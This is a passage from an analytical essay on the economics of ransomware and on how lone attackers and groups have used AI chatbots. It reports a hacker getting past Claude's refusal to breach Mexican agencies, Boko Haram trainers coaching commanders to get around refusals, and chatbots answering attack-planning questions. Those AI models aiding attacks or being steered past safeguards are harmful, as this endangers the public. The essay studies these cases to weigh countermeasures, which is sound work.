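In ransomware as a service, an operator writes the ransomware and runs the servers behind it, including a "leak site", a web page that names victims and publishes their stolen files if they refuse to pay. An affiliate rents these tools, gets into a company's network, steals data, locks files and negotiates the ransom. Some affiliates buy access from brokers, hackers who break into networks and sell the entry. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, an article on the annual figures of the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis, reports that brokers received about $14 million in 2025. Victims paid about $820 million in ransoms that year, so payments for access were small compared with ransom income.

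The affiliate usually keeps 80% of the ransom and the operator gets 20%, according to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of the ransomware group LockBit by Gray, Manatova and colleagues. In most schemes the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share, so the affiliate has to trust the operator. LockBit's victims instead paid the affiliate, who sent 20% to the operator. The operator kept the only tool that could unlock the files, so an affiliate who didn't pay the commission couldn't unlock them for the victim.

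No court enforces agreements between ransomware operators and affiliates, so an operator has a reason to be honest only while he expects future commissions to be worth more than what he could steal today. In early 2024, Change Healthcare, an American medical payments processor, paid $22 million to BlackCat, LockBit's main rival. Giving the affiliate 80% would have left BlackCat's operators with $4.4 million, which is $17.6 million less than they would have had by keeping everything. The FBI had seized their site a few weeks earlier, so they may not have expected to earn that much again. The affiliate complained that they had kept his share, and BlackCat shut down. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* calls this an apparent exit scam. If it was, police pressure can make criminals cheat one another just by lowering the income they expect in future.

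Victims have to trust criminals too. A company that pays for a key to unlock its files can test it immediately, but if it pays the criminals to delete stolen data, it has only their promise that they will.

### Operation Cronos

On 20 February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and their partners announced that they had taken over LockBit. According to the NCA's *Operation Cronos* page, LockBit was responsible for an estimated 25% of ransomware attacks in the previous year. The NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* reports that the agencies seized the system in which affiliates built their attacks, the leak site, the source code, the servers of a data-theft tool and 28 servers belonging to affiliates. They also froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained more than 1,000 keys that victims could use to unlock files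 for free. Police arrested only two people, in Poland and Ukraine, while the United States had two more defendants in custody and unsealed charges against two Russians.

The NCA kept the leak site running for a week and filled it with posts about LockBit. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* reports that investigators found 187 affiliates in the seized system, a count that later rose to 194. Affiliates who logged in saw a message from the NCA that greeted them by user name, told them the police had records of their victims and chats, and wished them a nice day. FBI official Brett Leatherman said the aim was to make LockBit "radioactive" to other criminals, as quoted in Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025).

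In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia identified Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's administrator and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, the same amount he had once offered to anyone who could discover his identity.

He caused part of the damage to his reputation himself. Axios lists his ban from two large criminal forums among the signs that the strategy had worked, but the forums banned him at the end of January, three weeks before the takedown, in a dispute over money with an access seller. The ban still made the takedown more effective because, as the security company Trend Micro points out, he could no longer use the forums to reassure his affiliates.

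Western police cannot arrest Khoroshev while he stays in Russia, but other suspects travel. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes a further round of arrests announced in October 2024, including that of a suspected LockBit developer whom police caught on holiday.

### Most affiliates earned nothing

The seized records gave an unusual view of how a whole population of small actors performs. The counts in the middle column below come from the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The right-hand column comes from the database of LockBit 4.0, Khoroshev's attempted comeback. Unknown hackers stole and published the database in May 2025, and Gray and colleagues analysed it.

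| | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | About 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Up to 114 of the original 194 had paid thousands of dollars to join, put themselves on a police list and made no money. The 148 who built attacks built more than 7,000 between June 2022 and February 2024, or about 47 each. (To build an attack is to generate a customised copy of the ransomware, and many copies never reach a victim.)

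A LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022. LockBit's administrator apologised, gave the hospital its decryption key for free and said he had expelled the affiliate. But the affiliate stayed on, built another 127 attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and collected several ransoms.

These counts can help deter recruits. LockBit advertised to them with promises of sports cars, and a beginner who believed the advertisement would have greatly overestimated *p*, his chance of success. The true figures correct that estimate, and publishing them takes only a press release. The figures probably matter less to the man with 127 attacks, who already knows his own record.

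Gray and colleagues say that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54% before the takedown to 11.5% after it. But the 54% is the share of affiliates who received a ransom among those who built an attack (80 of 148), so the two figures can't be compared. The matching figure for the later period is 10 of 54, or 19%, which makes the fall about threefold rather than nearly fivefold. The later affiliates also had only four months to earn anything, while some of the earlier ones had two years.

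LockBit's income still collapsed. American prosecutors allege that it had collected at least $500 million by early 2024, or about $9 million a month since it began. In the leaked database, 18 victims paid $2.5 million in just over four months, or less than $0.6 million a month, and a single ransom made up 86% of the total. LockBit's administrator said that the thieves had reached only a minor "lite" system, so the true figure may be higher. But by then he was charging $777 to join and no longer vetting applicants, which suggests that the business was struggling.

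### Where the affiliates went

By May 2024 the NCA counted 69 active LockBit affiliates, but many of the others had not quit ransomware. Coveware's *Ransomware actors pivot away from major brands in Q2 2024* (2024) describes significant increases in attacks by BlackSuit, RansomHub, Medusa and other groups within weeks of the disruptions. Some of these attacks used techniques that only LockBit's or BlackCat's affiliates had used before. Coveware negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figures describe its own clients.

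Other affiliates worked without a ransomware group's brand. Coveware calls them "lone wolves", a label that includes small groups and has nothing to do with terrorism. They accounted for 10% of its cases in the second quarter of 2024, when the category first entered its list of leading attackers. Coveware thought that most were experienced criminals who had left a damaged group or feared that a famous name would attract the police. Their share was 17% in the second quarter of 2026, the largest on the list, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The category combines many unconnected people, so ranking first doesn't make it the largest single attacker.

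Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts groups with leak sites. There were 51 in early 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025, while the ten largest groups' share of listed victims fell from 68% to 57%. Then the market turned round, and in the first quarter of 2026 the ten largest had 71%, more than before the takedown. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* names Qilin, Akira, 0APT, The Gentlemen and DragonForce as the leaders of 2026, with Qilin claiming 901 victims. (Both sources rely on what the criminals post, and LockBit padded its own list with old victims after the takedown.)

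I suspect, though I can't prove it from the figures, that the market concentrates again because affiliates and victims both prefer a brand with a track record. A large brand is more dangerous than a small one, but it also keeps everyone's details in one place, so police don't have to infiltrate 85 small groups separately.

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free unlocking tools and seized leak sites. In 12 of them, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, seven groups stopped, eight carried on and two changed their names. Meurs and colleagues conclude that interventions work, that displacement is limited and that frequent small actions may be better than rare large ones.

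Several things weaken these conclusions. Ransomware groups are short-lived anyway, and the study does not estimate how many of the seven would have stopped without police action. Displacement is measured only by whether a group takes a new name, which misses affiliates who leave for a rival, as Coveware was seeing. The before-and-after counts also cover very different lengths of time. LockBit had 1,574 recorded victims before the February 2024 takedown and 19 after it, but the data end on 4 March, two weeks later. It listed about 19 victims a week in the eight months before the takedown and about 10 a week in the two weeks after, so the immediate fall was roughly half.

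In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, a report from RUSI and the research group Virtual Routes, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues offer a better way to judge interventions. They rate each one on its severity, its scope, how long it lasts and how easily criminals can reverse it, and the signal it sends. They separate the effect on the targeted group from the effect on the whole market, and warn against mistaking publicity for impact. These two effects differed in the case of LockBit, which never regained its position, although rivals absorbed many of its customers within weeks. A year after the takedown, Paul Foster of the NCA told Computer Weekly that the threat from ransomware "has plateaued, but not decreased", which he considered good news because it had been rising until then.

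### Did victims stop paying?

Chainalysis estimates the yearly total by following payments to cryptocurrency wallets it has linked to criminals. It finds more wallets as time passes, so its first count for a year is always too low.

| Year | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | About $900 million expected |

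Ransomware payments fell by more than a quarter in 2024, the year of the LockBit and BlackCat disruptions. They rose by about 1% in 2025, comparing the first count for each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* and Flashpoint both report an 8% fall in 2025, but that figure compares the first count for 2025 with the later count for 2024.

Ransomware criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 but took in about the same money, so their average takings per claimed attack fell by about a third. But the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, which suggests that fewer victims are paying and that those who do are larger.

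The share of victims who pay is less certain. Chainalysis put it at 28% for 2025, a record low, according to The Record. Among Coveware's clients, it was 28% in the first quarter of 2024, rose to 36% in the next quarter and then fell unevenly to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). But a survey by the security company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about the same as in the previous four years.

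Some of the gap comes from Coveware also counting cases in which the attackers only stole data, where just 15% of victims paid. This doesn't explain the whole gap. Attackers encrypted data or disrupted systems in about 42% of Coveware's cases, and if every other case was pure theft, about a quarter of the victims in that 42% paid, which is still half of Sophos' figure. The rest may come from differences between the samples, since Coveware's clients have hired a firm whose standard advice is not to pay. Coveware's figures are probably more reliable for the trend than for the level, and the decline started well before Operation Cronos, from 85% in early 2019.

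Police found on LockBit's servers that the group had kept data belonging to companies that had paid for its deletion, which gave victims a new reason to refuse to pay. Coveware admits that, before this, advisers had often told clients LockBit would keep its word because its income depended on it. In a more recent case, in June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer data from the software company Klue, which appears to have paid. A second set of criminals then turned out to have samples of the same data, and also demanded money.

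Victims seem to have learned the same lesson from repeated thefts. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) follows one group, Cl0p, through three mass thefts. In an early one, Cl0p hit 100 to 150 organisations, and nearly 20% paid. In the next, through the file-transfer program MOVEit, it hit 2,000 to 3,000, and about 2.5% paid. In 2024 it hit several hundred more, and Coveware recorded no payments. The MOVEit theft may still have been the most profitable, because about 50 to 75 victims paid, compared with 20 to 30 in the earlier theft.

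Attackers without a brand have even more trouble winning victims' trust, because they have no record that a victim could check. Police therefore hurt a business that depends on trust when they scatter its members, even if every member keeps attacking.

### Scattered Spider

Russian affiliates who stay in Russia have little to fear from a Western court, but many of the hackers known as Scattered Spider live in Britain or the United States and are in their teens or early twenties. They are a loose set of acquaintances, not an organisation, and many came out of the Com, an online network that the European Commission also connects with the abuse of children. They specialise in ringing a company's IT help desk in fluent English, pretending to be an employee who has lost his password, and asking for a new one.

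Members of Scattered Spider rent ransomware when they need it. Coveware noticed that in 2024 some of them used Qilin's after their previous supplier, BlackCat, collapsed. In 2023 they disrupted MGM Resorts' casinos, and the company put its losses at about $100 million. In April 2025 they were the main suspects in an attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

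People in the Com want reputation as well as money. They boast about their break-ins and feud with one another, and Veeam lists "clout" and political causes among the motives of unaffiliated attackers. An attacker who wants admiration gains from hacking a famous victim even if it pays nothing, so a company's refusal to pay lowers *G* by less than it would for a criminal in Moscow who only wants money. Punishment can also have surprisingly little effect. Arion Kurtaj, a teenager in Lapsus$, an earlier group of the same sort, was on bail and living in a hotel under police protection when he hacked the makers of *Grand Theft Auto*. The police had taken his laptop, so he used a phone, the hotel television and a streaming stick. In December 2023 a court sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

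The police caught people fairly quickly. In July 2025, less than three months after the Marks & Spencer attack, the NCA arrested four suspects aged 17 to 20. In August an American court sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old from Florida, to ten years in prison for thefts connected with the group. In September American prosecutors accused Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old from London, of taking part in about 120 intrusions whose victims had paid at least $115 million. If the accusation is accurate, the intrusions linked to one teenager brought in nearly fifty times as much as all 75 affiliates of LockBit 4.0 combined.

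At the end of July 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, said it had seen no new intrusions it could directly attribute to Scattered Spider since the British arrests. It also warned that others were using the same methods. Within weeks, people posting under a joint name that combined Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and a data-theft group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the attack that halted production at Jaguar Land Rover. The Record reported economic damage of more than $2.5 billion.

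In the second quarter of 2026, ShinyHunters made up 12% of Coveware's cases, second only to unaffiliated attackers. Deceiving staff had become the most common way into a victim's network. The arrests probably stopped the people arrested, but anyone willing to phone staff and deceive them can copy the technique.

### Is there a bank to close?

Arrests and takedowns leave the suppliers in business. Another approach is to look for a chokepoint, and the classic example comes from junk e-mail. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues traced spam from the message to the payment. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and identified who provided the domain names and servers. They also placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks collected the card payments. Many companies supplied domain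 names and servers, so a seller who lost one could replace it quickly and cheaply. But three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and a new merchant account takes much longer to get because a bank has to approve it.

Follow-up research in 2012 found that when brand owners complained to the card networks, banks closed the sellers' accounts, and spammers grumbled on their forums that Visa was ruining them. Nobody had to identify or arrest a spammer, which is why chokepoints matter when attackers are numerous and anonymous.

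We can roughly measure how much a chokepoint matters by multiplying the share of attacks that depend on it by the time attackers need to replace it. If LockBit's affiliates, who carried out 25% of all ransomware attacks, each lost six weeks of work, the takedown prevented a week and a half's worth of the world's attacks. That is similar to the effect of the better seizures of denial-of-service websites. Closing a service behind 95% of attacks for the same six weeks would prevent nearly four times as much.

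Ransomware has several candidates, and none is as good as the three banks.

Access brokers are a less promising target than they first appear, because the access they sell is not scarce. In one firm's data, its average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which The Record attributes to oversupply.

Hosting companies that ignore police complaints are stronger candidates for police action. Chainalysis, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that action against shared infrastructure can hit ransomware affiliates, fraudsters and state-backed hackers at the same time. TRM Labs argues in *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* that such suppliers are easier to disrupt than ransomware groups because they are less careful about their own security. Both may be right, but they sell tracing services to governments. American and European authorities sanctioned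 or charged the people behind several hosting and laundering services in 2025, and ransom payments stayed flat that year. Some of the sanctions came late in the year, so it is too early to call this approach a failure.

Ten operators account for 71% of listed victims, but affiliates have switched operators within weeks. Some may soon not need an operator if an AI system can write the ransomware for them.

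Spam customers paid by card, which required a bank's permission, but ransomware victims pay in cryptocurrency, which doesn't. Criminals still have to convert the ransom into ordinary money somewhere, but Gray and colleagues found one LockBit affiliate using four different exchanges.

The closest equivalent to the three banks may be the victims who pay the ransoms. They are usually lawful companies with lawyers, insurers and known addresses. Sanctions can put pressure on them, because paying a sanctioned person can itself be an offence. A RUSI workshop of 35 specialists discussed this policy in 2025, and RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* describes its purposes as exposing criminals, making it harder for them to collect money and damaging other criminals' trust in them. Attribution is again the weak point, because a group can change its name or borrow another's, so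 a company may not know whom it is paying.

### How far does this carry over to people who attack alone?

Police action against ransomware has had moderately encouraging results. Most of what worked relied on features that a person planning a violent attack often lacks, so the results may not apply to small actors in general.

Affiliates want the ransom, so persuading victims not to pay makes the crime less attractive. The victims of a massacre have nothing similar to withhold, except perhaps publicity. Scattered Spider falls somewhere between these cases, which may be one reason the technique has continued after the arrests.

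Affiliates also attack repeatedly, so even a late arrest can prevent some attacks. If police had caught the man who attacked the children's hospital halfway through his next 127 attacks, they would have prevented about 63 of them. Arresting someone who plans a single attack helps only if it happens beforehand.

The affiliates' dependence on suppliers matters most. Every affiliate had to register on one system, so the NCA got 194 user names from it and could frighten all the affiliates with one message. There is no such register of people considering an attack with a kitchen knife, and they have no supplier to start distrusting. The comparison is better for someone who needs a material or service that few companies sell, and so has to order from a stranger who may refuse the order, report it or be an undercover officer.

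## What have individuals and small groups done with AI so far?

Most of the public evidence on what small actors have done with AI comes from their saved chatbot conversations. There are usually two copies, one on the AI company's servers and one on the user's phone. AI companies look at the server copy when they investigate an account, and police find the phone copy after an arrest or a death.

### Counting the violent cases

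Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) is a press release from a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. It counts more than 30 publicly known incidents of terrorist, extremist or mass violence in which the people involved used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, is narrower. It leaves out propaganda and examines twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. (The same text puts the number found since the start of 2025 at "at least eleven", so one of the twelve may be older.)

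These numbers are small beside terrorism as a whole. EU member states reported 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) recorded a notable rise in plots that involved AI during the same year. The totals are too small to prove much, but AI had not set off a general surge in attacks by then.

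People in Broekaert and Webber's database used AI to learn about subjects from explosives to avoiding detection, to make pictures of the attacks they had in mind, and to refine their plans through follow-up questions. The pictures don't make an attack easier to carry out, and may reflect the plotter's wishes more than his abilities. The follow-up questions are more worrying because, unlike a search engine, AI can tell a confused beginner what he has misunderstood.

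The cases on these lists have little in common except the use of AI. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) mentions the first four in this table. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports the Indian case, and ICCT reports the Canadian one.

| Case | Reported use of AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions about materials, shops and the law | The bomber died and several people had minor injuries |
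| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Help with writing a manifesto | A 16-year-old allegedly stabbed three pupils |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Bombing of a fertility clinic |
| Long Island, New York, June 2025 | Alleged help with making seven explosive devices | Arrest |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making by a cell aligned with al-Qaeda | A deadly explosion |
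| Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged use in planning a school attack, details not public | Arrest of a teenager |

A knife attack like the one in Finland does not require a chatbot, and a cell, not a lone actor, carried out the New Delhi attack. The total of more than 70 deaths seems to include everyone who died in an attack linked to AI, regardless of how much the AI contributed, so it is a poor guide to how many of those people would have survived without chatbots.

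That question is about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the means he already has. None of these cases includes a comparison with what the attacker would have done without AI, and Veilleux-Lepage says it remains unclear whether the tools gave these people abilities they would otherwise have lacked. In a survey he cites, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, about twice the share in 2023. If attackers used it at the same rate as other adults, about 34 of every 100 had used it by 2025, and some of those probably asked it something about their plans. The number of linked cases would also have roughly doubled over those two years, even if the chatbots had helped nobody.

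The lists hardly ever include people who asked a chatbot about an attack, got a refusal or a useless answer, and gave up, so they make AI look more helpful to attackers than it is. They also make AI use look rarer than it is, because an attacker who deleted his conversations or ran an open-weight model on his own computer may be listed without any link to AI.

### The Las Vegas bombing

The first case in the table is one of the best documented. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American special forces soldier, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before it exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel, according to MPR News' *Soldier shot self in head before Cybertruck exploded* (2025).

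The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas put his questions to ChatGPT five days before the explosion and a day before he picked up the truck, judging by the dates in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* reports that he asked at least 17 questions within an hour, in plain English and without any of the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals. He asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to make a purchase without giving his name. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device (CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police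 say*).

ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger an hour or two of searching. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the answers contained only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal acts. The company has an interest in saying so, but a search engine can answer questions about shops and quantities. Livelsberger also had military training that most people lack. KTNV's *Investigators* (2025) reports that he still bought a different product from the one he thought he was buying. It also reports that investigators could not establish what set off the explosion, so it is unclear whether he used everything he had asked about.

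The small damage doesn't show that the advice was worthless, though. The police concluded that the device could have caused mass casualties, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*. The truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force. Livelsberger wrote that he meant to kill only himself, but investigators found material in the truck that seemed intended to injure people.

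He had no criminal record, and neither the FBI nor the local police had heard of him. The questions he typed were one of the few warnings he gave outside his own notes, and McMahill did not believe any agency had the means to detect them.

### How much is easier information worth?

In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction and too little about guns and bombs, which kill thousands of people every year. He cites the Las Vegas case and the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose attacker had allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. He writes that many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, so easier access to public information could make them deadlier. His main comparison is between the Oklahoma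 City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, and the much cruder Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

The Oklahoma bombers learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel. Determined people could therefore find the information thirty years ago, so AI would matter mainly for less determined people, such as those who, in Righetti's account, give up after a month or two. Livelsberger's crude device shows that military training does not guarantee competence.

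Broekaert and Clarke expect less from AI. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, they judge that it makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but the likelier kinds only moderately so, although small gains in efficiency can add up over time. They stress the difference between knowledge that can be written down and skill that comes from practice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Brobst could accept most of this, because a small improvement in many ordinary attacks might kill more people than a rare catastrophe. The disagreement is largely about how often attacks fail for lack of information, and the public cases are too few and too thinly described to settle it.

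### Hackers whom the companies caught

The record of cybercrime is fuller because AI companies can watch hackers use their models. The largest published sample is Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's AI model that writes and runs programs.

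Most of these 832 people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used the model to develop tools, mostly malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection or get past defences. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into, which is harder because attackers have to react to what they find.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds together the user's profile, the model's contribution and the harm done or possible. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. That is a large change, but three things make it hard to interpret:

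- The growth came mostly from the activities that carry the greatest weight in the scoring, such as working inside a victim's network. The rise therefore shows that people tried more dangerous things with Claude, which is worth knowing, but not that they succeeded more often.
- Anthropic was getting better at detecting misuse during the year, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the rise.
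- They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they could not see what the same people did with other companies' models.

Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation may be weaker because the sample includes only banned accounts. Skilled users can attract attention through their methods, while unskilled users may do so only by asking for something unusually alarming. The two groups would then look more alike among banned accounts than among everyone who attempted misuse.

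CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) relies on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers with middling resources are likely to gain most from AI. States such as Russia and China could already do most of what AI offers, and novices can't recognise a model's mistakes. AI tools advertised to criminals for as little as $300 often produced faulty code, and two kinds of ransomware shared the same flaws because both came from templates that one AI tool had generated. The ransomware gang Akira is in the middle group. Its members know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the time and staff to work on a large scale.

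A hypothetical example shows why moderately skilled attackers might gain the most from AI, and why this might not last. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A novice catches none of the model's mistakes, a moderately skilled attacker fixes three quarters of them, and an expert fixes 95%.

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | With a model that gets 80% of steps right | With a model that gets 98% of steps right |
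|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 11% | 82% |
| Middling | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Expert | 90% | 90% | 99% |

With the weaker model, the middling attacker gains 40 percentage points and the novice only 11, but with the better model the novice gains 82 and the middling attacker 75. Whether the middle gains most therefore depends on how often models make mistakes. Much of CSIS's evidence also comes from 2025 or earlier, and its view that autonomous attacks were still "largely aspirational" quickly became outdated. The intrusion by AI agents in Taiwan, for example, took place in July 2026.

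The clearest example of a single person gaining from AI is the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. One capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to explore hundreds of servers and refine his attacks. Claude at first refused to help, but he got around the refusal and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes. He directed every stage himself. AI enabled him to work through nine agencies, though he may well have been able to break into one without it.

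Few studies in this literature compare results with and without AI. CSIS cites one from Microsoft, which found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on deceptive emails written by AI as on conventional ones. At that rate, 222 AI-written emails would get as many clicks as 1,000 conventional ones. The gain would be larger for fraudsters who write clumsy emails than for those who already write convincing ones.

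CSIS also quotes a CrowdStrike figure that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. That number has the same weakness as the lists of terrorist plots. If a gang that already carries out many attacks starts drafting its emails with a chatbot, the count may include all of its attacks, even those it would have carried out without AI.

### Boko Haram's AI units

An organisation can use the same chatbots in ways that a lone actor can't. The best evidence comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described both main factions using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other systems to maintain weapons, plan attacks and review what had gone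 wrong.

Foreign trainers taught the factions to use AI systems. Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and showed commanders how to phrase requests and get around refusals. Both factions then set up units to question the AI systems, manage paid accounts and train others. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent questions through a commander or the unit and received answers the same way.

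If an account is blocked, a lone actor has to solve the problem himself, while a member of one of these units could switch accounts or ask the trainers. The movement could also survive bad results. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump. This contrasts with what a former fighter told Juelich, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

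Unlike most of the lone-actor cases, the interviews include before-and-after comparisons. One man said the group's bombs had become more powerful with AI's advice. Another said the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. But the foreign trainers arrived with the laptops and may have passed on their own expertise. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

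The 27 are also former members recalling events they may have discussed with one another. The dates of their interviews are unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them mostly in 2023 and 2024, and the Washington Examiner in 2025 and 2026. AI systems improved greatly over those years, so earlier accounts would be weaker evidence of what a group could do with AI now.

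The units may also make the factions less dependent on a few experts. Broekaert and Clarke describe how Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A group that can ask an AI system questions might lose less when a specialist dies, although it would still lose his practical skill.

Supporters who know a group only through its publications have had much less help. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the statement. The magazine's suggestions included asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Boko Haram's commanders received coaching, but trainers had to travel, laptops had to be handed over, and contacts outside Nigeria had to help with accounts and payments.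 Informants or intercepted messages could expose any of those dealings, whereas Livelsberger needed only his phone.

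## How much does AI help a novice?

Real cases lack a comparison with ordinary tools, but an experiment can provide one. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, randomly assign some to have access to AI systems and the rest to use only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and give everyone the same task. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Assignment must be random because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't.

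The gap between people's performance with and without AI can sound more or less alarming depending on how it is reported. If people get 5% of answers right without AI and 17% with it, AI has added 12 percentage points, multiplied the success rate by 3.4 and multiplied the odds of success by 3.9. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift study" because the term doesn't specify the experiment's design, the quantity researchers are estimating, or even whether AI helped.

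### Questions on a computer

The 5% and 17% success rates come from an experiment in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). It gave 57 people with little or no experience of biology experiments eight sets of questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The group with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The paper's summary describes this group as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the success rate was about 3.4 times as high with AI.

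The effect is still large. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten people did six of the eight sets and the other 47 typically did one coding task each.

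The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, about twice the score of novices using them. The gap should shrink if people learn to rely on the models more or hand them the whole task, so experiments with 2025 users may understate how much the same models could help someone with more practice.

In one of the eight sets, AI made no clear difference. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Both groups had received the scientific paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI is most useful for finding the right source, which neither group needed to do. The result is shaky because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

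### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Previous laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

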